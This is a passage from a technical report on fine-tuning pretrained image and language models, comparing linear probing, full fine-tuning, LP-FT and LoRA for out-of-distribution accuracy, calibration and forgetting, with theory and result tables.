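Head misalignment, φ, measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal head v⋆: φ² = |(v₀ · v⋆)² − (v⋆ · v⋆)²|. It is usually large when v₀ is random or zero.

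The angle θ_max compares the input directions the features respond to with the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is 0 if some combination of the features depends only on directions the training data cover. In the worked example, the cosine is 0.6. If B had been (1, 0), the cosine would have been 0, and fine-tuning would only have rescaled the feature, harmlessly.

The proof shows that the model is wrong on some inputs whether or not its head comes close to v⋆. The features never change in the directions missing from the training data, so the model can be right there only if the head comes close to v⋆. But the head starts far away, and because the head and the features change together, moving it that far also changes the features of the training data. A head close to v⋆ then no longer fits them.

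In the worked example, when OOD inputs vary equally in both directions, the bound is 0.15 and the actual error is 0.158. The bound is rarely this close. If the head had started at −1, φ would be 0 and the bound would guarantee nothing, even though fine-tuning would predict −0.6 for (0, 1). The bound also shrinks as the number of features grows. With 768 features, as in the BERT-sized models discussed below, a zero starting head and ‖w⋆‖ = 1, the bracket is at most 0.009 − ε, so the bound guarantees nothing if the features are even slightly imperfect. The theorem establishes an error in at least one direction outside the training data. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the result holds in every such direction but have not proved it.

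In their theory, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero as the pretrained features approach the ideal. But if the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error, because it can adjust the features until a head fits the data exactly, which no head can do on frozen, imperfect features. The theory therefore predicts a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy only when the pretrained features are good.

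### Ten image shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers in 2022. Some models were pretrained on unlabelled images and others, the CLIP models, on images paired with text. For most datasets, they tried six learning rates for fine-tuning, chose one using ID validation data, and averaged three runs. On ID data, fine-tuning was on average about two percentage points more accurate than linear probing. The table shows OOD accuracy for each shift.

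| Shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL (photos from another collection) | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (close replica) | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each category) | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes, such as polar bears for black bears) | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| DomainNet (sketches to photos, paintings and clip art) | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
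| FMoW (satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe) | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 (close replica) | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A (photos that classifiers get wrong) | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 |

Fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy on the two close replicas, as the theory would suggest. Probing did better on the other eight datasets, but most of its average lead comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Without those three, the lead falls to 1.2 points. On DomainNet, fine-tuning did worse both OOD and ID (84.5% ID, against 89.4% for probing), possibly because the training set has only about 20,000 images. All three large leads came from CLIP models, whose pretraining covers a wide variety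 of images. That fits the idea that fine-tuning does more damage when the pretrained features are good.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the condition on feature quality by repeating the Living-17 experiment with an older pretrained model whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. With this model, fine-tuning beat linear probing both in distribution (96% to 92%) and out of distribution (71% to 66%).

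Ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern if fine-tuning reached good OOD accuracy early and then lost it. To check this, the researchers chose both methods' settings by OOD test accuracy, including when to stop fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's average rose to 61.3% and probing's to 67.1%, so better stopping closed little of the gap. FMoW was the only dataset where the better method changed, with fine-tuning reaching 40.2% and probing 37.1%.

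The theory also predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of ID images further than those of OOD images. On Living-17, the average distance between an image's features before and after fine-tuning was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. This matches the predicted order, but OOD features still moved 89% as far as ID features, and they moved 85% as far on Entity-30 and 77% as far on DomainNet. In the proof, features in the missing directions don't move at all. On FMoW, OOD features moved 15% further than ID features, contrary to the prediction, and probing still outperformed fine-tuning in the main comparison. These distances only weakly support the distortion explanation. The accuracy results are stronger evidence that the trade-off exists in image models than that distortion causes it.

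### Do language models meet the conditions?

The proof requires good pretrained features, a large distribution shift and a starting head far from the ideal one. Large shifts are common in language, but the other two conditions often don't hold.

Features are good in this sense if a single linear head can be right on both ID and OOD inputs. Linear probing on ID data tests only the ID part. In the image experiments, probes were about two points behind fine-tuning on ID data. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found much wider gaps for RoBERTa-base, a model of BERT's size and design. Probing scored 64.7% and fine-tuning 78.7% on yes/no questions about a passage, 57.7% and 74.7% on judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and 73.1% and 88.1% on recognising paraphrases.

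A probe that can't do the task on familiar text has little accuracy to preserve on unfamiliar text. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, which doesn't specifically train it to represent whole sentences in a way that lets a single linear layer tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases. For tasks like these, the appropriate comparison is probably the image model with worse features, where fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

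A BERT-style classifier starts with a random head, as the theory assumes, while a model that answers in words uses its pretrained output layer. That layer isn't always a good starting point, since untuned T5-large did little better than guessing on out-of-distribution sentiment classification. A newer model that already labels most reviews correctly would start with smaller errors, and if the theory carries over, fine-tuning would change its features less. This may be why models that generated their answers were more robust than models with a new head in Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering study.

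Tomihari and Sato give a version of the gradient argument for networks of any shape. When training starts, the features of an input x change by approximately

η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, V₀ the starting head and δᵢ the gap between the correct label of training example i and the model's predicted probabilities. K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a weight change that moves the features of xᵢ also moves those of x. In the two-layer linear network, K is simply the overlap between the two inputs. It is zero for perpendicular inputs, which gives Kumar and colleagues' result again.

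In a language model, a tweet and a product review share many words and pass through the same weights, so K is unlikely to be zero. Fine-tuning on reviews will therefore probably move the features of tweets too. OOD accuracy depends on whether this movement makes tweets easier or harder to classify, which the formula doesn't show.

The formula treats fine-tuning as one small, linear step away from the pretrained weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested this kind of approximation on 14 language tasks, and Tomihari and Sato report that prompt-based fine-tuning behaved consistently with it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work did not measure how closely fine-tuning follows the linear approximation, and proposes a training method that makes this measurable. The approximation is least reliable for long training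 at high learning rates, where features are likely to change most.

### How fine-tuning changes BERT

Two older studies measured what fine-tuning does to BERT's features. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on inference between sentences (MNLI), question answering (SQuAD) and grammatical parsing. For each layer, they took 5,000 tokens, calculated how similar every pair was in the original model and in the tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean the tokens had kept the same arrangement.

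Full fine-tuning updated every layer, but the model's representations changed mainly in the top layers. After MNLI training, the second-to-last layer's representations still had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the pretrained model. SQuAD training changed little up to layer 7 of 12, while training on parsing changed the representations from layer 4 or 5 onward. Freezing the lower layers confirmed this pattern, as MNLI accuracy hardly fell unless the last two layers were frozen too.

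Merchant and colleagues also found that features changed more for text from the fine-tuning dataset than for random Wikipedia sentences. The direction of this difference is consistent with feature distortion, but the comparison does not test distribution shift as this report defines it, because the Wikipedia sentences resemble BERT's pretraining text and have no associated task. SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so for SQuAD the two sets differ more in format than in source. Merchant and colleagues did not measure OOD accuracy.

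The tuned models still retained most of BERT's linguistic information. New classifiers trained on their frozen features lost at most 2.9 F1 points on any of eight linguistic tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. So fine-tuning mostly rearranged this information and erased little of it. A head trained on the rearranged features could still use them, so this kind of distortion would be partly repairable.

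Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped a task's examples by label, measured the distance between every pair of groups in feature space, and compared the distances before and after fine-tuning. In the upper layers of BERT-base, the correlation between the old and new distances stayed above 0.5. Fine-tuning pushed the groups apart but largely kept their relative positions.

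The same method showed that fine-tuning made the layouts of training data and unseen data less similar. In a BERT model with 29 million weights, the correlation between the layouts of the training and test sets fell from 0.96 to 0.72 for part-of-speech tagging, and from 0.82 to 0.44 for a task that sorts prepositions by function. On the preposition task, the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the features also fell, from 86.3% to 85.1%, the only such drop in the study. Since the test sets were ID, this looks like feature distortion on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning seems to fit the features to the training examples themselves as well as to their source. Zhou and Srikumar did not test whether the layouts diverge more for text from other sources.

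Both studies compare distances or similarities between examples, and these measures can miss changes that affect a head. If fine-tuning rotated every feature vector in the same way, the distances would not change, but the old head would give wrong answers. In *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), rotating a language model's activations preserved every distance between them, and the effect on the model's behaviour varied with the state of the model. A high similarity score therefore does not show that a head trained earlier still works, and a low score does not show that the features have become less useful.

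### A test on sentiment

Tomihari and Sato measured both accuracy and feature changes. They trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on the three out-of-distribution sentiment datasets from Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, with 1,000 examples from each source and five random seeds.

| | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval tweets | SST film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probing (%) | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
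| Accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Distance that fine-tuning moved the features | 19.4 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| Label separation before fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 16.9 |
| Label separation after fine-tuning | 3.74 | 2.03 | 1.49 | 22.6 |

Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on all three OOD datasets, the opposite of the usual result for images. The differences on DynaSent and tweets were small relative to the variation between seeds, but on film reviews fine-tuning was almost 16 points ahead. The probe was also nearly six points behind on Amazon, so the pretrained features don't seem good enough for the theory to predict that probing would do better.

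The features moved slightly further for Amazon reviews than for the OOD texts, much as they did in the image experiments. This difference is not reliable, because in a second set of measurements in the same paper, the features moved further for film reviews (20.3) than for Amazon reviews (19.8).

Label separation is more informative. It compares the distance between examples with different labels to the spread among examples with the same label, so a linear head can tell the labels apart more easily when it is higher. Fine-tuning nearly tripled it on Amazon reviews but raised it by only 5% on DynaSent, 20% on tweets and 34% on film reviews, even though the OOD features moved almost as far as the ID features. In this experiment, fine-tuning improved the OOD features less than the ID features but did not damage them, which would explain why the tuned model beat the probe and still did poorly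 on tweets.

This experiment used one small model, one task and few training examples. The Amazon-trained probe also started from features that separated the labels poorly. A fairer test of the theory would use a larger model whose frozen features already separate reviews by sentiment, because fine-tuning could then distort useful features.

### Evidence from newer models

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a generative language model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found that they pointed in nearly the same directions, even after substantial training. It then broke the activations into many small components with recognisable meanings, such as greetings or foreign-language words, and found that fine-tuning had switched some of them on or off. Specific components can therefore change even when the activations move little overall.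 Whether these changes affect OOD accuracy depends on which components a task uses.

*CLSGen* (2026) examines a generative model with a separate classification output. When the researchers trained the model only to classify, its written answers agreed less and less with its classifications, beginning at the start of training. This is forgetting, but it resembles the mechanism that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which training adapts the model to one output and leaves another mismatched.

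Narrow training can be fairly harmless when a model keeps its original output layer. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, on one category of a general instruction dataset, in which questions are answered from a supplied passage. The model's loss on held-out text from the wider dataset rose by only 0.06 nats, so it assigned each correct token about 6% less probability on average. The learning rate was an ordinary 0.00001, and the researchers used the run as a control because it caused so little damage. To produce a clear failure on the original instruction data, they raised the rate fifteenfold and removed the usual gradual warm-up.

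## Training the output layer first, then the whole model

In Kumar and colleagues' theory, full fine-tuning distorts features because it starts from an output layer, or head, that is far from the ideal one. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) tries to avoid this by training the head before changing any pretrained weights. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the training texts through the frozen pretrained model and save their features.
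2. Fit a head to those features, usually by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
3. Copy this head into the model in place of the random one.
4. Fine-tune every weight, including the head, at several learning rates.
5. Keep the version with the best accuracy on held-out in-distribution (ID) data.

The first two steps add little computation, because the large model only has to process each text once. Kumar and colleagues cite uses of the recipe going back to 2016, but its earlier users weren't trying to improve out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

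### Probing time, head penalty and learning rate

The length of the probing stage affects how much the features change during fine-tuning. In the formula from the previous section, each feature update is proportional to the errors that remain when fine-tuning begins. A thorough probe leaves small errors, so the features stay close to their pretrained values. A shorter probe lets the features change more, which may be better when the pretrained features suit the task poorly. Tomihari and Sato cite a 2023 study by Ren and colleagues on the importance of this choice, but in their own experiments they fitted the head by logistic regression. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues trained each stage for five passes through the data, so that LP-FT used the same computing time as ten passes of plain fine-tuning.

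Both studies put an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the weights, on the head. Kumar and colleagues chose its strength by ID validation accuracy, except on ImageNet, where they did not tune it. Tomihari and Sato used cross-validation, which produced a useless head on one dataset. That dataset, WSC, tests what pronouns refer to and has only 498 training examples. The size of the probed head (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) fell to 0.0002, compared with about 0.8 for a random head. All the methods then averaged 63.46% on WSC, probably by always giving the more common label. Before fine-tuning from a probed head, it is worth checking that the probe beats this majority-label baseline.

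The best learning rate after probing is often lower than for plain fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates of 0.0001 to 0.001 for plain fine-tuning and 0.00001 to 0.0001 after probing. In Tomihari and Sato's language experiments, probing first lowered the chosen rate tenfold on Amazon reviews and on CB, a small inference dataset, but left it unchanged on four other datasets. A sensible search would include the ordinary rate and a tenth of it. It should also test plain fine-tuning at the same low rates, since otherwise a benefit of the lower rate could be mistaken for a benefit of training the output layer first.

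### What the theory proves

Proposition 3.7 of Kumar and colleagues covers the case of perfect pretrained features, in which one head gives the correct answer for every ID and OOD input. If the training data vary enough to determine every weight of the head, linear probing finds that head. Fine-tuning then starts with this gradient for the head:

∇_v L = 2 Σᵢ (v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ) Bxᵢ

The error v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ, which appears in the gradient for B in the previous section, is zero for every training example, so fine-tuning changes neither v nor B, and OOD error stays at zero. With a random starting head, OOD error is above zero throughout training.

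The proposition shows that the second stage does no harm when probing alone would already be perfect. Kumar and colleagues call the proposition "just a first cut result". For imperfect features, they could not prove an upper limit on LP-FT's OOD error, because the path that fine-tuning takes has no formula except in special cases.

A small example shows why such a limit is hard to prove. Suppose that the pretrained model computes one feature from three input numbers, with B = (0.8, 0.4, 0.5). The training examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer to both is 0.6. No head can fit both, because the feature is twice as large for the first as for the second. With very small training steps, the three methods end with these predictions:

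| Method | (1, 0, 0), correct answer 0.6 | (0, 1, 0), correct answer 0.6 | (0, 0, 1), OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.720 | 0.360 | 0.450 |
| Fine-tuning from a head of 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.367 |
| LP-FT | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.462 |

If the correct OOD answer is 0.5, LP-FT comes closest, and it also fits the training data exactly. But if the correct answer is 0.4, plain fine-tuning comes closest and LP-FT is furthest off. The training data are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which method will do better. That depends on the pretrained feature's error in a direction the training data don't cover.

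### Results on images

On the ten image shifts in the previous section, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy ID and 68.9% OOD. Its OOD average was nearly ten points higher than plain fine-tuning's and nearly three points higher than linear probing's. LP-FT had the highest ID accuracy on every training set except FMoW (satellite images), where it scored 51.8% and plain fine-tuning scored 56.5%.

Much of LP-FT's OOD lead over probing came from the two shifts from CIFAR-10, where it was 5.6 and 10.8 points ahead. On Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, the two methods were within about a point of each other in OOD accuracy, and LP-FT's main benefit was one to three points more ID accuracy.

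Better ID accuracy does not fully explain LP-FT's advantage over plain fine-tuning. When Kumar and colleagues compared versions of both models that each scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL, the photos from another collection, and plain fine-tuning scored 81.8%. LP-FT also changed the features less, by a factor of about 9 on the satellite images and about 1,000 on DomainNet.

The second stage can still lower OOD accuracy somewhat. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with two CLIP models, LP-FT scored 77.0% and 86.1% OOD, while probing alone scored 78.6% and 87.6%. Plain fine-tuning scored 67.3% and 81.5%. A simpler alternative to LP-FT is to train everything at once with a learning rate ten times higher for the head. In the main Living-17 experiment, this raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, about halfway to LP-FT's 82.6%.

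Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained CLIP on 16 images for each ImageNet category. LP-FT averaged 54.1% on four OOD datasets, compared with 56.2% for plain fine-tuning, and was behind on all four. ID accuracy was nearly equal. But their plain fine-tuning kept CLIP's own method of classifying an image, which compares it with a text description of each category, so it did not start with a random head. It also trained all 150 million weights, while LP-FT trained only 87 million. The result is therefore weak evidence about random heads, but it does suggest that a head fitted to a few examples can be worse than one the model already has.

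### Why a larger head means smaller feature changes

Tomihari and Sato give a second explanation for LP-FT's small feature changes, based on the size of the head. They use the neural tangent kernel, a first-order description of how a training step changes a model's outputs. For an input x, the change is approximately

η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ the starting error on training example i, as in the earlier formula for feature changes. The two parts are

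P(x, xᵢ) = (g(x) · g(xᵢ) + 1) I

F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ

Here g(x) is the pretrained feature vector, I is the identity matrix and V₀ is the starting head. K, from the earlier formula, measures how closely the features of two inputs move together. P comes from updating the head, so pretraining determines it and it is the same in probing and fine-tuning. F comes from changing the features and exists only in fine-tuning.

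The head appears twice in F but only once in the formula for feature changes. If the head is ten times larger, the same training step moves the features ten times as far but changes the outputs through F a hundred times as much. So the features need to move only a tenth as far to change the outputs by the same amount. Smaller starting errors and lower learning rates reduce the movement further.

Probing makes the head much larger because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Once a head gets most of the training examples right, enlarging it makes those predictions more confident and lowers the loss. In full fine-tuning, the features can also change to separate the labels, so the head changes less. On Amazon reviews, the head's size was 0.95 both before training and after plain fine-tuning, but about 120 after probing. Fine-tuning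 then moved the reviews' features by 2.3 when it started from the probed head, compared with 19.4 from a random one.

Tomihari and Sato tested the role of head size directly by multiplying the starting heads by factors from 0.1 to 100. Larger heads nearly always led to smaller feature changes, whether the head was randomly initialized or trained by linear probing. But they measured only feature changes in this experiment, so it can't show whether enlarging the head improves OOD accuracy.

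They also argue that the kernel after probing captures the data better, but the evidence is mixed. A classifier built directly from the kernel scored 86.3% with probing and 79.8% without it on CB, and 61.2% with probing and 57.2% without it on yes/no questions (BoolQ). On the other two datasets they tested, the kernel after probing did slightly worse.

### Results on language

Tomihari and Sato tested LP-FT with RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets. They trained for ten passes through the data, kept the version with the best validation score, and averaged the results over five seeds. The table shows their ID results. "LP-LoRA" means linear probing followed by LoRA. Scores are accuracies, except on CoLA, which uses a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100.

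| Dataset and task | Test examples | Probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | LoRA | LP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB, inference | 57 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RTE, inference | 277 | 57.7 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 3,270 | 64.7 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| WiC, word meanings | 638 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| WSC, pronouns | 104 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
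| CoLA, grammar | 1,040 | 46.3 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 408 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 872 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 94.5 | 50.9 | 94.2 |
| PubMed, medical abstracts | 2,500 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.9 |

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by two points or more on three datasets and was within a point of it on the rest. The largest lead was on CB, where three points is about two test examples. The PubMed task, labelling the role of each sentence in an abstract, gave a null result.

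The sentiment experiment from the previous section, which measures OOD accuracy, also included LP-FT and LoRA. The table shows their scores alongside those for probing and full fine-tuning.

| Method | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | Tweets | SST film reviews | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
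| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| LP-LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 |

Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT is more robust than full fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. LP-FT scored 1.1 points higher on DynaSent and 1.3 points higher on film reviews, but 0.2 points lower on tweets. On each dataset, the scores of individual runs had standard deviations of about one to three points, so differences this small could be due to chance. The average gain of 0.7 points is also far below the gain of nearly ten points on images, which is not surprising given how poor the frozen features were for this task.

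Feature movement did not predict OOD accuracy either. LoRA moved the features of Amazon reviews five times as far as LP-FT did, yet it had the best OOD average. LP-LoRA moved them about as little as LP-FT did and was more than two points worse OOD. The paper claims that LP-FT made the labels easier to separate than full fine-tuning did on OOD data, but its measurements show this only for DynaSent. Full fine-tuning separated them slightly better on tweets and clearly better on film reviews.

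### Calibration and its repair

A large head can make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Tomihari and Sato measured it on eight language tasks, and LP-FT had a higher error than full fine-tuning on six of them, though some of the differences were tiny.

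Temperature scaling often fixes this by dividing the model's scores for the labels by a number T, chosen on validation data, before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 reduces this to 88%. The order of the scores stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as shrinking the finished head by that factor.

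The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points, before and after scaling.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 13.6 → 1.8 | 18.9 → 2.4 |
| WiC | 25.9 → 8.9 | 29.5 → 7.7 |
| RTE | 21.2 → 5.1 | 21.7 → 5.5 |
| CoLA | 15.1 → 4.5 | 15.7 → 9.5 |
| CB | 15.6 → 14.6 | 13.9 → 13.1 |

Scaling helped little on CB, where the validation set has only 25 examples, and it increased the error on WSC. All of these measurements are ID. A temperature chosen on product reviews may be wrong for tweets, so someone who relies on the model's confidence should check that confidence on labelled examples of the text the model will handle.

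### Probing before LoRA

Tomihari and Sato also extend the theory to LoRA. In a two-layer linear model, after one small step, P is the same as in full fine-tuning, and F is approximately σ²r times the full fine-tuning F. LoRA's rank, r, is the inner dimension of its two small matrices, and σ² is the variance of their random starting weights. LoRA should therefore learn much as full fine-tuning does, but with a different balance between changing the head and changing the features.

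By their theorem, this approximation holds to within an error set by ε with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4). They used rank 8 in their experiments, where this expression is negative for every positive ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The expression can be positive only at rank 38 or higher. Their measurements support the approximation better, because at rank 8 the F matrices of the two methods had a similar structure on the four datasets they examined.

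The same measurements may help explain why probing first did not help LoRA on OOD sentiment. On CB, feature changes accounted for about 20% of the initial change in outputs under full fine-tuning but only 0.04% under LoRA. Since ordinary LoRA starts by training almost only the head, a separate probing stage may add little.

Probing did prevent what look like failed LoRA runs on SST-2 and MRPC. Without it, every seed gave the same score, as would happen if the model always chose one label. But the learning rate for LP-LoRA was tuned for these experiments, while plain LoRA used settings from an earlier study, so tuning could account for part of the difference.

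### Which models can use the recipe

LP-FT suits classifiers with a new head, including those built on current open models. It remains a standard comparison method in work on preserving robustness, and *BIRD* (2025) lists it among the strongest methods for transferring robustness from one model to another. The language results give little reason to expect a large OOD gain, but LP-FT takes little extra work to try alongside plain fine-tuning. It is most promising when the probe alone is nearly as accurate as full fine-tuning on ID data, because the pretrained features are then more likely to be worth preserving.

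A model that writes its answer in words already has a trained output layer, so there is no random head to replace. For CLIP, Kumar and colleagues suggest avoiding a random head by building the starting head from text descriptions of the categories. The closest equivalent for a language model is probably to keep the pretrained output layer and choose a prompt with which the untuned model already gets many answers right, so that fine-tuning starts with smaller errors.

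The "LP" in *LP-SFT* (2026) stands for "local-preserving", so the method is not a version of LP-FT. It first stores the original model's predictions for each token of the training answers. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty when the model changes the relative probabilities of plausible alternative tokens. If the original model gave three alternatives probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, training could lower all of them, but the penalty would favour keeping the ratio at 3:2:1. LP-SFT constrains the model's outputs on the training texts, while LP-FT changes only the starting point of fine-tuning.

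## Learning rate, training length and distance from the pretrained model

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, but how far the weights move depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the length of training, which sets the number of updates. A lower learning rate or shorter training should prevent most of the loss of robustness if the loss comes from moving the weights too far, but should help much less if it comes from updating all of them.

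Studies of learning rate, training length and distance from the pretrained model in language models have mostly measured forgetting. The direct evidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy comes mainly from image models. Kumar and colleagues raised the OOD accuracy of image models by only about two points when they used OOD data to choose settings and stopping times.

### A fivefold difference in learning rate

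Lin and colleagues fully fine-tuned open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On MedCalc, the clinical-calculation dataset, they trained for 20 passes through about 10,000 examples and kept the version with the best MedCalc score. They then measured forgetting with a general score, the average score across their general benchmarks. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

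| Method | Learning rate | MedCalc (ID accuracy) | General score (forgetting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| With a distance penalty | 0.000001 | 50.6 | 69.7 |
| With token reweighting (TALR) | 0.000001 | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 0.000005 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| With a distance penalty | 0.000005 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| With token reweighting (TALR) | 0.000005 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

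Raising the learning rate fivefold improved the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered the general-ability score by 31 points. Gemma3-4B got worse on both, falling from 55.9% to 55.1% on MedCalc and from 67.3 to 26.6 on general ability. Lin and colleagues point out that many studies reporting severe forgetting had used rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002, so some of that forgetting may have come from the choice of rate.

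The best learning rate depends on the data. On ESCI, the shopping dataset, a rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 when the models learned only to write a label, but not when they also learned to write out their reasoning. When DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, learned mathematics from 395,000 examples, 0.000005 gave the best trade-off, and 0.0000005 was too low to learn the task well. Higher rates reduced performance less on multiple-choice questions than on mathematics and programming.

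Low learning rates need longer training. At a rate of 0.000001, Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score only around the twelfth pass through the training data, so stopping after two or three passes would have made this rate look less effective than it is.

Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat each update as moving the model's next-token probabilities a fraction h of the way towards the training data, on a logarithmic scale. If the loss on the new task falls by Δ in total, the loss on general text rises by at most

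k₁Δ + k₂Δ²h

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so this bound never reaches zero however low the learning rate. It is also only an upper limit, and actual forgetting could be much smaller at either rate.

A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens (tokens the model gives a low probability) in a training example. A bare label contains few hard tokens, which fits the ESCI result.

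Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) reduces the influence of hard tokens by multiplying each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's current probability and τ is the median of the average losses of the examples in the batch. With τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 10% gets 0.01, the minimum weight. As the model learns a hard token, that token's weight rises.

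At the higher learning rate, TALR recovered 12 points of general ability and lost less than two points on MedCalc. But ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on general ability than TALR at the higher rate, and less than a point lower on MedCalc, so TALR is a poor substitute for a low learning rate. Adding TALR at the lower rate offered a modest trade, gaining about 2.5 points of general ability and losing 3.3 on MedCalc.

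### When a low learning rate fails to teach the task

MedCalc mostly tests abilities that models already have. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, chose a task that requires learning facts about 200 invented authors. Every name and date is new to the model, so the hard tokens are the ones it has to learn. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions about these authors, followed by the average change on four general benchmarks, which measures forgetting.

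| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| Distance penalty | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

The low rate prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning, and so did TALR. FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, varies the learning rate during training. They prove that one update with learning rate η can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

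C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where L is the current training loss and C₁ and C₂ are constants. FINCH keeps the first term roughly constant by making η proportional to 1/√L, up to a fixed maximum. If the training loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold. The usual schedule does nearly the opposite, reaching its highest rate early, when the loss is still large, and then lowering it.

In this test, FINCH learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot very little. It still updated every weight, which suggests that much of the usual forgetting comes from large early updates. The evidence comes from the method's inventors, who don't claim their bound is tight or their schedule is optimal.

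*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that low learning rates can fail. The researchers trained models on correct answers that the models had written. A rate of 0.00001 caused less forgetting than 0.0001 but didn't reach the same target score, even with ten passes instead of two. This low rate was ten times the one that worked on MedCalc, so advice to use a "small" learning rate is of little use without a number and a description of the task.

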